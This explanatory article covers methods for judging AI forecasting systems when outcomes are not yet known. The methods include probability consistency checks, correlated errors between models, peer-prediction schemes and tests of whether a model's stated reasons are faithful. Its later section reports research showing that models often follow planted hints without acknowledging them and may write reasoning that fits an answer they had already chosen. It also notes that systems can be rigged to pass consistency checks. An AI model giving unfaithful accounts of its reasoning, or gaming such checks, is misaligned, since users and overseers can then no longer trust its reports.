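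When two forecasts contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which one. Suppose an AI gives one event a 40% chance and gives a 50% chance to a second event that can happen only if the first does. Changing both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction. If the real chances are 50% and 40%, the change improves both forecasts. But if the real chances are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the change makes it less accurate.

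Contradictions like this are common because forecasting systems usually answer each question from scratch, with no record of their other answers.

### The main checks

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed in 2023 that researchers could test AI systems for consistency where they couldn't tell whether the answers were right. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contradicted themselves on simple pairs of forecasting questions. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended this to ten checks based on the laws of probability. (Paleka also led the later paper on the pitfalls of backtests.)

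The table applies the seven main checks to FutureSearch's forecast of a 7% chance that US colds will halve by 2040. The other numbers are invented. "Spray" means that regulators approve a nasal spray against colds by 2035.

| Check | Rule | Forecasts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 7% that colds halve, 93% that they don't |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same answer | 7% for "halve", 7% for "fall by at least 50%" |
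| Consequence | If A guarantees B, B is at least as likely as A | 7% for halving by 2040, 9% for halving by 2045 |
| And | Both events together are no likelier than either one, and no less likely than their sum minus 100% | 50% for the spray, 6% for the spray and halving |
| Or | At least one event is no less likely than either one, and no likelier than their sum | 51% for the spray or halving (anything from 50% to 57% passes) |
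| Conditional probability | Chance of A × chance of B if A happens = chance of both | 50% for the spray × 12% for halving if there is a spray = 6% for both |
| Expected evidence | The overall chance is the average of the chances with and without A, weighted by how likely each case is | 50% × 12% with the spray + 50% × 2% without it = 7% |

The other three checks are variations on these. One of them extends the conditional check to three events.

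### Turning a contradiction into a profit

Few systems will pass these checks exactly. An election model might give a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next, which is no reason to discard it. So a tester needs to measure how bad a contradiction is. Paleka and colleagues treat the forecasts as prices and calculate how much profit an opponent could guarantee by placing a set of bets against them. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

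If the prices never changed, the opponent could make an unlimited profit from even a tiny contradiction by betting more and more, so the calculation assumes that prices move as the opponent trades. They follow a standard rule called a logarithmic market maker. An opponent who moves the price of an event from q to r receives ln(r/q) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − r)/(1 − q)) dollars if it doesn't. One of these amounts is a gain and the other is a loss.

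Suppose a system gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The opponent moves the price of the event to p and the price of its opposite to 1 − p, so that they add up to 1. The total profit from the two trades is

- ln(p/0.5) + ln(p/0.4) if the event happens
- ln((1 − p)/0.5) + ln((1 − p)/0.6) if it doesn't.

The 0.4 appears because a 60% chance of the opposite implies a 40% chance of the event. Raising p increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the opponent's guaranteed profit is largest when the two are equal. This requires p²/0.2 = (1 − p)²/0.3, which gives p ≈ 0.4495. The profit is then ln(0.4495²/0.2) ≈ 0.01, or about one cent, whether or not the event happens.

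For any forecasts a for an event and b for its opposite, the same steps give a guaranteed profit of

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The profit is zero when a and b add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is 0.01 or more, so forecasts of 50% and 60% narrowly fail. Forecasts of 50% and 51% give a profit of only about 0.0001 and pass.

The measure penalizes the same gap more heavily near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% for an event and 1% for its opposite also add up to ten points less than 100%, but they allow a profit of 0.057. The 1% forecast implies odds of 99 to 1 on the event, while the 89% forecast implies only about 8 to 1.

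The paper also uses a second measure, based on an imaginary forecaster who simulates the future 400 times and reports how often each event happened. This forecaster would contradict itself slightly by chance. A system fails if its contradiction is so large that chance would produce one that size only about 1% of the time. For simple pairs, the two measures have nearly the same threshold.

### Whether consistent systems are more accurate

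Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency is related to accuracy, using 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. The answers to all of them became known between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training cutoffs. GPT-4o then wrote related questions, such as opposites and combinations, and another step filtered out any that didn't have the intended logical relation.

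The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, most of them both with and without written reasoning. Each model answered every question separately. The table shows how often o1-mini failed each check on the platform questions, and how strongly the guaranteed profit correlated with the Brier score across models. A correlation near 1 means that the less consistent models also forecast less accurately.

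| Check | o1-mini's failures | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional, three events | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |

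The conditional checks predicted forecast accuracy best on both sets of questions. Negation, the easiest check to run, predicted it moderately well on the platform questions but not on the news questions.

These correlations are less certain than they look. The comparison covered at most 14 forecasters, because the researchers left out those that did worse than always saying 50%, and several of the 14 were the same model with different instructions. Even with 14 unrelated forecasters, a correlation of 0.60 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.86. Better models also tend to do better on most tasks, and the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions. The conditional checks correlated with Brier scores clearly more strongly than the exam did, but several of the other checks didn't.

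The conditional checks should be more informative than the others in the table, because a system can pass all the others by answering 50% to everything. That system fails the conditional checks, since 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. To pass them, a system has to give answers that reflect something about how the events are related, or at least that two events are less likely to both happen than one of them is.

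Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, only on stock returns. They showed the models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. They collected 365,100 answers about 100 combinations of stock and date.

Andrews and Sarkar also searched for contradictions more thoroughly, because checking two or three forecasts at a time can miss a contradiction in a larger set. For example, if only one candidate can win, any two candidates could have a 40% chance each, but three could not. They calculated the largest profit an opponent could guarantee by betting on all the forecasts at once, with fixed prices and a total stake of at most one unit. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that this profit is zero if and only if some set of probabilities could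 have produced all the forecasts. If the profit is zero, no further consistency test of the same answers could find anything wrong, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*.

In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that a return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the range next to it, and 81.67% for the two ranges combined, which should have been 78.33%. An opponent can buy a third of a unit of each separate range and sell a third of a unit of the combined one, for a guaranteed profit of about 0.011. This also means that at least one forecast has to move by 1.1 percentage points or more to remove the contradiction. These profits aren't comparable with those of Paleka and colleagues, because the stakes work differently. For example, forecasts of 50% and 60% for opposite outcomes score 0.05 here but 0.01 under their method.

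The average profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings by consistency and by accuracy largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

This supports the earlier finding, but memorization could account for some of the correlation. The returns came from August to December 2025, and the training data of some of the models may include that period. A model that has memorized the returns will be both more accurate and more consistent. Andrews and Sarkar also caution that results about daily stock returns may not apply to other subjects.

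### Questions about distant years

Nobody has shown that more consistent forecasts are also more accurate on questions about distant years, where users most need a sign of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks built from 900 questions due to resolve by 2028. The questions include whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union and whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three years in a row. When GPT-4o answered the questions in 2024 with written reasoning, it failed 49% of the negation checks and 66% of the conditional ones. Researchers will be able to score those saved forecasts once the questions resolve, but they will need forecasts saved from many models to find out whether the more consistent models were also more accurate three years ahead.

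Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a single day's return 2, 5 and 10 years later. The average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008 at all three horizons, about four times GPT-OSS-120B's figure for the next day. The longer horizons may not be the reason for the difference, because these questions also had more complicated wording to allow for companies that might no longer exist.

### Making a system consistent

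If consistent systems are more accurate, making a system consistent might improve its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. Their program asked the model a question and its opposite, then replaced the first answer with the price an opponent would have chosen, such as 45% in the example above. They also applied the procedure to its own output up to four times.

After four rounds of forcing consistency on negation, the model's average violation on that check had fallen from 0.036 to 0.004. But its average violation on the conditional check had more than doubled, from 0.062 to 0.131, and its Brier score had worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Forcing consistency on paraphrases instead improved the Brier score slightly, to 0.175, and using expected evidence improved it to 0.173. Paleka and colleagues conclude that forcing consistency on one check doesn't reliably improve accuracy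 or performance on the other checks.

The opponent's prices are guaranteed to beat the model's on the combined score for both questions, but not on each question separately. If the forecast for an event drops from 50% to 45% and the event happens, that forecast gets worse, and only the improved forecast for the opposite outcome makes up for it. Someone who cares only about the original question can therefore end up with a worse forecast.

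This is more likely if the system handles opposites badly, and there is evidence that GPT-5.1 does. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* gave it a web search tool and asked it 1,587 ForecastBench questions and the opposite of each. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on the opposites. It would have scored 0.152 on the opposites too if it had subtracted its original forecasts from 100%. Its forecasts for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but their sum was off by about 22 percentage points (the root mean square, which gives extra weight to large misses).

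The paper's remedy is a smaller model trained to reconcile the answers. For each question, this model reads a group of about seven related questions, with GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning, and produces new forecasts. This cut the contradictions by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, to 0.138.

The further experiments suggest that consistency was not what improved the accuracy:

| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Change in violations, nested events |
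|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −83% |
| Trained model, no reward for consistency | −9.7% | −37% |
| Trained model, not shown the reasons | −2.7% | −79% |
| Average of ten runs of GPT-5.1 | −6.6% | −53% |
| Smallest changes that remove all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile its own answers | +4.0% | −100% |

Events are nested when each guarantees the next, as winning by at least five points guarantees winning by at least one. The model trained without a reward for consistency was just as accurate but much less consistent. Without the reasons, it was nearly as consistent but lost most of the gain in accuracy. Telling GPT-5.1 to reconcile its answers, the cheapest method, removed every measured contradiction but made the forecasts worse.

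Both lead authors work at Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of an investment firm, so they have some interest in the method's success. To their credit, they report that its accuracy advantage over averaging ten runs was not statistically significant.

Training a system for accuracy may improve its consistency more than training it for consistency improves its accuracy. Andrews cites a 2025 finding by Chandak and colleagues that training a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions reduced contradictions on Paleka and colleagues' checks, even though the training did not target consistency.

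### Consistent and wrong

A system's forecasts can be consistent with each other and still all be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecasts all follow from one belief, so no opponent can make a guaranteed profit from them, although anyone who waited a day could make one.

A more realistic system could go wrong because of a single mistaken assumption. In the earlier example, the forecast for halving colds was 7% or 18%, depending on how likely a transformative acceleration in AI was assumed to be. A system's forecasts could be consistent with each other under either figure, so consistency checks can't help a user choose between them.

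A developer can also make a system pass consistency checks without improving its forecasts. Software could turn every negated question into its positive form, ask the model once and subtract the answer from 100%. The system would then pass every negation check, even if the model's answers were random. Saving old answers would likewise let it pass checks that repeat a question. A developer who publishes consistency scores should therefore say whether the system was trained or programmed to pass those checks. The 82% to 90% reductions in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* are for the same three kinds of contradiction that the training penalised.

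Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping some test questions secret, or having a second AI system look for new checks that the first is likely to fail. They expect that passing many different checks would be hard without a consistent picture of the world. That seems plausible, but a consistent picture can still be false.

### A ten-minute test

A user can run the most informative checks with six questions. For the forecast about colds, these would be:

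1. Will US respiratory infections halve by 2040?
2. Will US respiratory infections fail to halve by 2040?
3. Will regulators approve a nasal spray against colds by 2035?
4. If they do, will infections halve by 2040?
5. If they don't, will infections halve by 2040?
6. Will regulators approve a spray by 2035 and infections halve by 2040?

At the price and speed of Alexander's forecast, the six answers would cost $48 and take about five minutes if the user started them together. Each question needs a new session, with any memory feature switched off. GPT-OSS-120B almost stopped contradicting itself when Andrews and Sarkar asked it all 14 of their basic questions in one message. A test in a single conversation would therefore make the system look more consistent than it is for users who ask one question at a time.

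The questions need careful wording. "Will the Democrats win?" and "Will the Republicans win?" are not opposites if a third party could win, so their probabilities can correctly add up to less than 100%. All six questions should define "halve" the same way. The condition should also matter to the outcome and be uncertain, because a condition that is almost certain to hold hardly tests anything.

The user can then turn the answers into several estimates of the same chance. Suppose the system directly forecasts a 7% chance that colds will be halved. It also gives a 90% chance that they won't be, which implies a 10% chance that they will. It gives a 50% chance of the spray, a 20% chance of halving with the spray and a 4% chance without it. Together, these three answers imply a 50% × 20% + 50% × 4% = 12% chance of halving. They also imply a 50% × 20% = 10% chance of both the spray and the halving,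 but the system's direct answer for both is 6%.

Forecasts of 7% and 10% don't count as a contradiction under the 0.01 threshold. A direct forecast of 7% fails the negation check only when the answer about the opposite implies about 13% or more. A direct forecast of 1% fails when the implied figure is about 4% or more, and one of 50% fails when it is 40% or less, or 60% or more. But the threshold is a convention, and users should care more about whether the difference would change their decision. A donor who would fund the project at 10% but not at 7% can't rely on this system's 7%.

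A user usually learns more from a failed check than from a passed one. If good systems fail a given check 10% of the time and poor ones 50%, a failure multiplies the odds that the system is poor by 5, while a pass multiplies the odds that it is good by only 1.8. These rates are guesses, and o1-mini failed more than half of its negation checks, so a user shouldn't dismiss a system over one failure. Some systems' answers vary from run to run, so it helps to ask the first question twice. This variation explained little of the inconsistency in Andrews and Sarkar's main test, where 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical on all five runs.

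For a few more dollars, the user could repeat the first question with an irrelevant remark added. Andrews and Sarkar tested remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" and "I had coffee this morning, by the way". Most of them made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts significantly more inconsistent, in the worst cases by a factor of about ten. The most harmful remarks were that the user had a gut feeling the probability was around 70% and that the user felt optimistic. People often include such remarks when they ask about their own projects, and they would do better to leave them out of the real question too.

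If the answers disagree, the user should compare the reasons given for each. One answer may rest on a fact missing from another, such as a delay to the nasal sprays, and should then get more weight. If the reasons don't settle the disagreement, the range from 7% to 12% is a minimum estimate of the forecast's uncertainty, and the real chance could lie well outside it.

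## Comparing forecasts from several sources

A user can also compare a forecast with other forecasters' answers to the same question. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance that US colds would halve by 2040. As Astral Codex Ten reports, Scott Alexander then asked Preseen's system, which gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, who said 5–10% depending on an ambiguity in the wording. He was pleased that the answers were so close.

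The agreement between the superforecaster and the two AI systems offers limited reassurance, because anyone who knows that 50 years of work on cold vaccines have failed would probably give a low number. Alexander doesn't say whether the superforecaster had seen the AI forecasts before giving hers. Her range also matters to a donor, because the same project is worth twice as much at a 10% chance of success as at 5%. Alexander himself wasn't persuaded when the same two systems agreed that the AI treaty he was hoping for had very little chance.

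### When a second forecast adds information

A second forecast helps mainly if its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose several forecasters are each typically wrong by s, with no general tendency to be too high or too low, and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of n forecasts is then typically wrong by

s × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n).

This makes n forecasters worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, a formula that *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish in 1965. If each forecaster is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, the average is typically wrong by this many points:

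| Correlation of errors | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | Unlimited forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| 0.8 | 9.3 | 9.1 | 8.9 |

Shared errors also make forecasts agree. Two forecasters who are each typically off by 10 points would typically differ by 14 points if their errors were independent, but by only 6 if their errors had a correlation of 0.8. Close agreement is therefore most common when forecasters share errors, which is also when it is the weakest evidence of accuracy.

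*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Brier score of an average forecast exactly equals the average of the individual scores minus the variance of the forecasts. Averaging the two systems' forecasts of 7% and 8.8% therefore improves on their average score by 0.00008, whether or not colds halve.

Differences among forecasts don't necessarily make them more useful together. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) distinguishes weakly correlated errors, which make a crowd useful, from mere spread among the estimates. A seller could run five copies of one system and add random noise to each. The forecasts would look varied, but averaging them would only remove the noise the seller added.

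Agreement is better evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. If two people separately work out a long sum and both get 4,817, they are probably right. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) makes a similar point about language models solving reasoning problems. If the models' errors are unrelated, their wrong answers differ and the correct one gets the most votes. Agreement between two forecasters who both think something is unlikely is weaker evidence, because they can easily give probabilities within two percentage points of each other.

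### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 71 models on about 14,000 from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Mistakes were more alike between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. The second finding suggests that shared mistakes will persist as models improve.

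When models share mistakes, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models in which the best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied ten models that judge other models' work and found an average error correlation of 0.21. By the formula above, the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The most accurate judges made even more similar errors.

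None of these tests involved forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found that the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. It concludes that asking all three is only marginally more informative than asking one.

This probably overstates the problem, because Spiro measured each error against the outcome, which is either 0 or 1. Suppose every event has a 20% chance of happening, and two forecasters each independently say 10% or 30% at random. Their mistakes about the probability are unrelated. But whenever an event happens, both forecasts are far below 1, so their measured errors have a correlation of 0.94.

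The human crowd's Brier score on these questions allows a rough correction. It was 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. If the crowd's score reflects only the randomness that no forecaster could avoid, the correlation between the models' avoidable errors was about 0.5. The correlation was higher if the crowd also made avoidable errors. At 0.5, the three models would be equivalent to one and a half independent forecasters. All three also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging can't remove an error that every model makes in the same direction.

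Aitchison and colleagues tested newer models on 113 yes-or-no Metaculus questions from 2025. They looked for the best combination of forecasts from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a model they had trained for forecasting. The best combination used every model except Kimi. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Grok was only third best on its own, but its forecasts were less like the others'. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could largely replace the other.

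These figures are uncertain because they have no confidence intervals and the researchers picked the best combination using the same questions on which they scored it. The researchers also work for Mantic, which sells forecasts. But the pattern is what the mathematics predicts, and it isn't limited to language models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines 28 models that forecast Covid-19 in the US. It calculates that averaging their forecasts would have cut the error by 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated. The actual reduction was 34%.

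### Common causes

Language models learn from much of the same public internet text, and companies train them in similar ways to be helpful. Spiro suggests that these similarities, along with similar architecture, cause the shared errors, but did not test which matters most.

Forecasting systems from different companies can also share a base model and news sources. FutureSearch's system relied on the timeline in Intercept's own roadmap, and Preseen's may well have found it too. If the roadmap is too optimistic, both forecasts could be too high. When a question has a prediction market, both systems can copy its price, as many entries on ForecastBench seem to do. Their agreement then adds no information beyond the market price.

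A human forecaster has no base model but can read the same roadmap or ask an AI. Spiro looked for signs that Metaculus forecasters had moved towards language models' answers after ChatGPT's launch, and found none beyond a general movement towards the truth. However, the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated.

A user who wants a second opinion should look for a forecaster likely to make different mistakes, even if it is slightly less accurate, and should get its forecast before showing it the first one. If the two disagree, comparing their sources may expose a mistake the user would have missed had the forecasts agreed.

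### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasters try harder when someone will score their answers, but scoring is difficult to arrange for forecasts about 2040. One solution is peer prediction, which scores forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) proposes recruiting forecasters with strong track records and dividing them into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast, and the closer she gets, the more she earns. If she expects the other team to research the question carefully and reach the most accurate answer it can, her best strategy is to do the same.

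The method depends on that expectation. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, with a prize if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who changed her answer alone would lose the prize. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the serious modelling, and that it leads to the same answer whoever does it, the only stable outcome is for all three to say 500 million.

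Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including oil prices, temperatures and Covid-19 cases. The researchers offered one group prizes for accuracy and another prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and told a third that nobody would score its forecasts. On the main measure of accuracy, the first two groups scored almost the same (p = 0.40) and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used the whole range of values each person thought possible, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (p = 0.03) but still beat the unscored one. This is good evidence that the incentive works over a few weeks when the panel forecasts well, but it doesn't show that a panel would be worth matching on questions about 2040.

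Independent teams of excellent forecasters can agree on a great deal and still be badly wrong about something basic. In a second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from Covid-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. But in early August 2020, their combined median forecast for total deaths that year without any new policy was 280,000, and the actual number was about 379,000.

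Forecasters can also have reasons to report something other than their beliefs. Someone who thinks the other team is too optimistic can improve her score by making her own forecast more optimistic. Someone who has read an obscure foreign article can improve hers by ignoring it if the other team won't find it. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend large teams, which are more likely to find such an article. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. In an anonymous survey after the second study, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though by only about 15% on average.

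Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method for long-range questions. Using it with AI forecasters would create a further difficulty, because copies of one model are likely to miss the same article. Two teams built on the same model could match each other's forecasts without either having researched the question well.

### Self-resolving markets

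Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use a later, better-informed forecast in place of the outcome. For the question about colds, their market would work as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds her own evidence and states a probability.
2. After each forecast, the organiser closes the market with a small fixed probability, such as 2%, so nobody knows who will be last.
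3. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee.
4. The organiser pays everyone else according to whether she moved the forecast towards the final one.

If a forecaster changes the market's probability from m to q and the final forecast is r, her payment is

r ln(q/m) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − m)).

Suppose the unit is $100, the market's forecast is 7%, and a forecaster with good news about nasal sprays raises it to 10%. She earns $1.39 if the final forecast is 12% and loses $0.94 if it is 6%.

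The forecaster earns most, on average, by reporting the average of the final forecasts she thinks possible. If the later forecasters are honest and believe her, that average is her own probability. If she expected later evidence to raise the forecast on balance, she should have raised her own already.

The flat fee is there because a forecaster near the end might otherwise gain by exaggerating. The last forecaster would partly believe her and move in the same direction, and the formula rewards agreement on a confident forecast more than agreement on an uncertain one. Evidence from enough later forecasters dilutes her influence. If each forecaster has one clue that is right 70% of the time, the formula in Srinivasan and colleagues implies that 45 later forecasters are enough to keep the expected effect of any lie on the final forecast below one percentage point. If the clues are right 80%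 of the time, 21 are enough.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that each forecaster then does best by being honest, provided that the others are honest too. The proof assumes that all forecasters are rational, don't mind risk and start from the same beliefs, and that each has some evidence of her own. It also assumes that, if we already knew whether colds would halve, one forecaster's evidence would not help us predict another's.

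AI could easily supply the forecasts. At FutureSearch's price, 45 would cost $360. But 45 runs of one system that read the same web pages would break the assumption about independent evidence. If they all relied on an over-optimistic roadmap, the final forecast would be too high even though nobody had lied, and the market would pay the earlier forecasters for moving towards it.

Collusion can also defeat the market, because the proof covers only a forecaster who lies alone. If one person secretly controls every account after the market reaches 7%, the first account can raise the forecast to 90% and the rest can keep it there until the market closes. The first account then earns $208, about 150 times as much as the honest forecaster in the example. But forecasters can't profit by all repeating the previous forecast, because the payments are zero if nobody moves it.

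### Peer prediction with AI systems

Srinivasan and colleagues leave testing their market to future work, and report that tests of related methods on people have had mixed results. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. It scores a model by how much its answers help a second model predict the answers of other models, and reports that the method resists deception. The models answered questions rather than making forecasts, so the result is only indirect evidence about forecasting systems.

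A developer could train one version of a system to predict other systems' forecasts and another to predict outcomes, then compare their accuracy on questions that resolve within a month. The first version would probably learn the errors that the other systems share, because reproducing them would improve its training score. The test should include many questions on which those systems were all wrong in the same direction.

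## Checking the reasons a system gives

Forecasting systems usually give written reasons, which researchers call a rationale, with their numbers. A user can check parts of a rationale today, even if the question won't resolve until 2040. FutureSearch's forecast of a 7% chance that US colds will halve came with claims about how many viruses cause colds, when new products will be ready and whether people will use nasal sprays.

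### The parts of a rationale

| Part | How to check it | A mistake this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of the question | Compare the system's definitions with the user's own | The system counted people who catch a cold, but the user meant the number of colds |
| Cited sources | Open the page and look for the claim | The page says nothing of the kind |
| Quoted facts | Look for a second source | The launch date for a spray is out of date |
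| Base rate | Ask which past cases the system counted | The system left out the successes |
| Arithmetic | Do it again | The steps don't multiply to the stated answer |

Checking all 212 sources behind the 7% forecast would take about 35 hours, but checking ten picked at random would take less than two. If all ten support the claims, the user can be fairly confident that no more than about a quarter of the 212 are faulty. That isn't very reassuring, so it is better to check the few sources that matter most to the forecast, such as Intercept's own roadmap.

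Base rates are harder to judge, because several can be correct at once. Suppose one system counts 20 projects to prevent colds, none of which worked, and another counts 10 campaigns against infectious diseases, 3 of which halved infections. Their forecasts would start from base rates of 0% and 30%. A user can see which cases a system chose and object to them, but people may not agree on which cases are right.

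The weight given to each consideration is the part a user can't check, because she has nothing to compare it with.

### Multiplying out the steps

Some rationales make the weights more visible by dividing a forecast into steps. With invented numbers, the steps for colds might be:

- a 60% chance that a new nasal spray reaches the US market by 2033
- a 40% chance that it works against most cold viruses, if it reaches the market
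- a 35% chance that enough people use it regularly, if it works
- an 80% chance that infections halve by 2040, if enough people use it.

The chance that all four steps happen is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.35 × 0.8, or about 7%. If the user finds out that one dose would protect people for a whole winter, she might raise the third step from 35% to 70%, which would double the overall chance to about 13%.

Small errors in the steps compound into a large error in the answer. If each step's probability should be 10 percentage points higher, the final chance is 14%, and if each should be 10 points lower, it is 2.6%. Few users could confidently say that any of these steps was wrong by 10 points.

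A user should also check that the system estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier steps had happened. People are more likely to use a spray that works, so if the system had instead estimated how many would use an average spray, it might have put the third step at 20%, and the answer would have been 4%.

A chain can also leave out other ways to reach the same outcome. If there is a 2% chance that colds halve in some other way when the chain fails, the total rises from 6.7% to 8.6%. Long chains are especially likely to give answers that are too low, because each extra step lowers the answer and the forecaster may not look for other routes.

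These checks assume that the system used the chain to reach its answer, but a language model could instead arrive at 7% first and then write four steps whose probabilities multiply to 7%.

### Whether the reasons produced the forecast

A rationale is faithful if it describes what actually led the system to its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (how coherent and understandable an explanation seems to people) and utility (whether it helps them do what they want). An explanation can be very plausible without being faithful.

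Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, so a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the professor.

Older models did poorly on this test. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, described the influence of such hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason this way. Later that year, researchers at Anthropic used six kinds of hint and reported rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

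*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 70% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 40% to 90%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

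The results depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a language model acting as judge found that the reasoning depended on it in 54% of cases. A looser method, which accepted simple phrases such as "the professor believes", gave 97%. This suggests that models nearly always mention the professor but often don't present the opinion as the reason for their answer.

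Users may also see less than the researchers did. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that the models mentioned the hint in their working about 87.5% of the time but in the final answer only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A user who receives only a summary could therefore miss an influence that appears in the full reasoning.

Hints are a narrow test, because the researchers know in advance what to look for. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead judges an explanation by whether it helps predict what a model will do when its input changes. In one example, the inputs of a random-number function had the misleading names "max" and "min", and the model Gemma misdescribed the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 responses,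 which supports the explanation that the names had caused it.

Models' own explanations do fairly well by this standard. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they helped other models predict what the model that wrote them would do in related cases. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions but left the rest wrong.

Users also can't infer from accurate answers that a system's reasons are faithful. *RFEval* (2026) judged 49.7% of outputs from 12 open-source reasoning models unfaithful, usually because the reasoning was inconsistent with the answer. After accounting for differences between models and tasks, it found no significant link between accuracy and faithfulness. Forecasting contests don't necessarily check the reasons systems give. Prophet Arena, a benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), records each system's rationale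 but doesn't use it in scoring.

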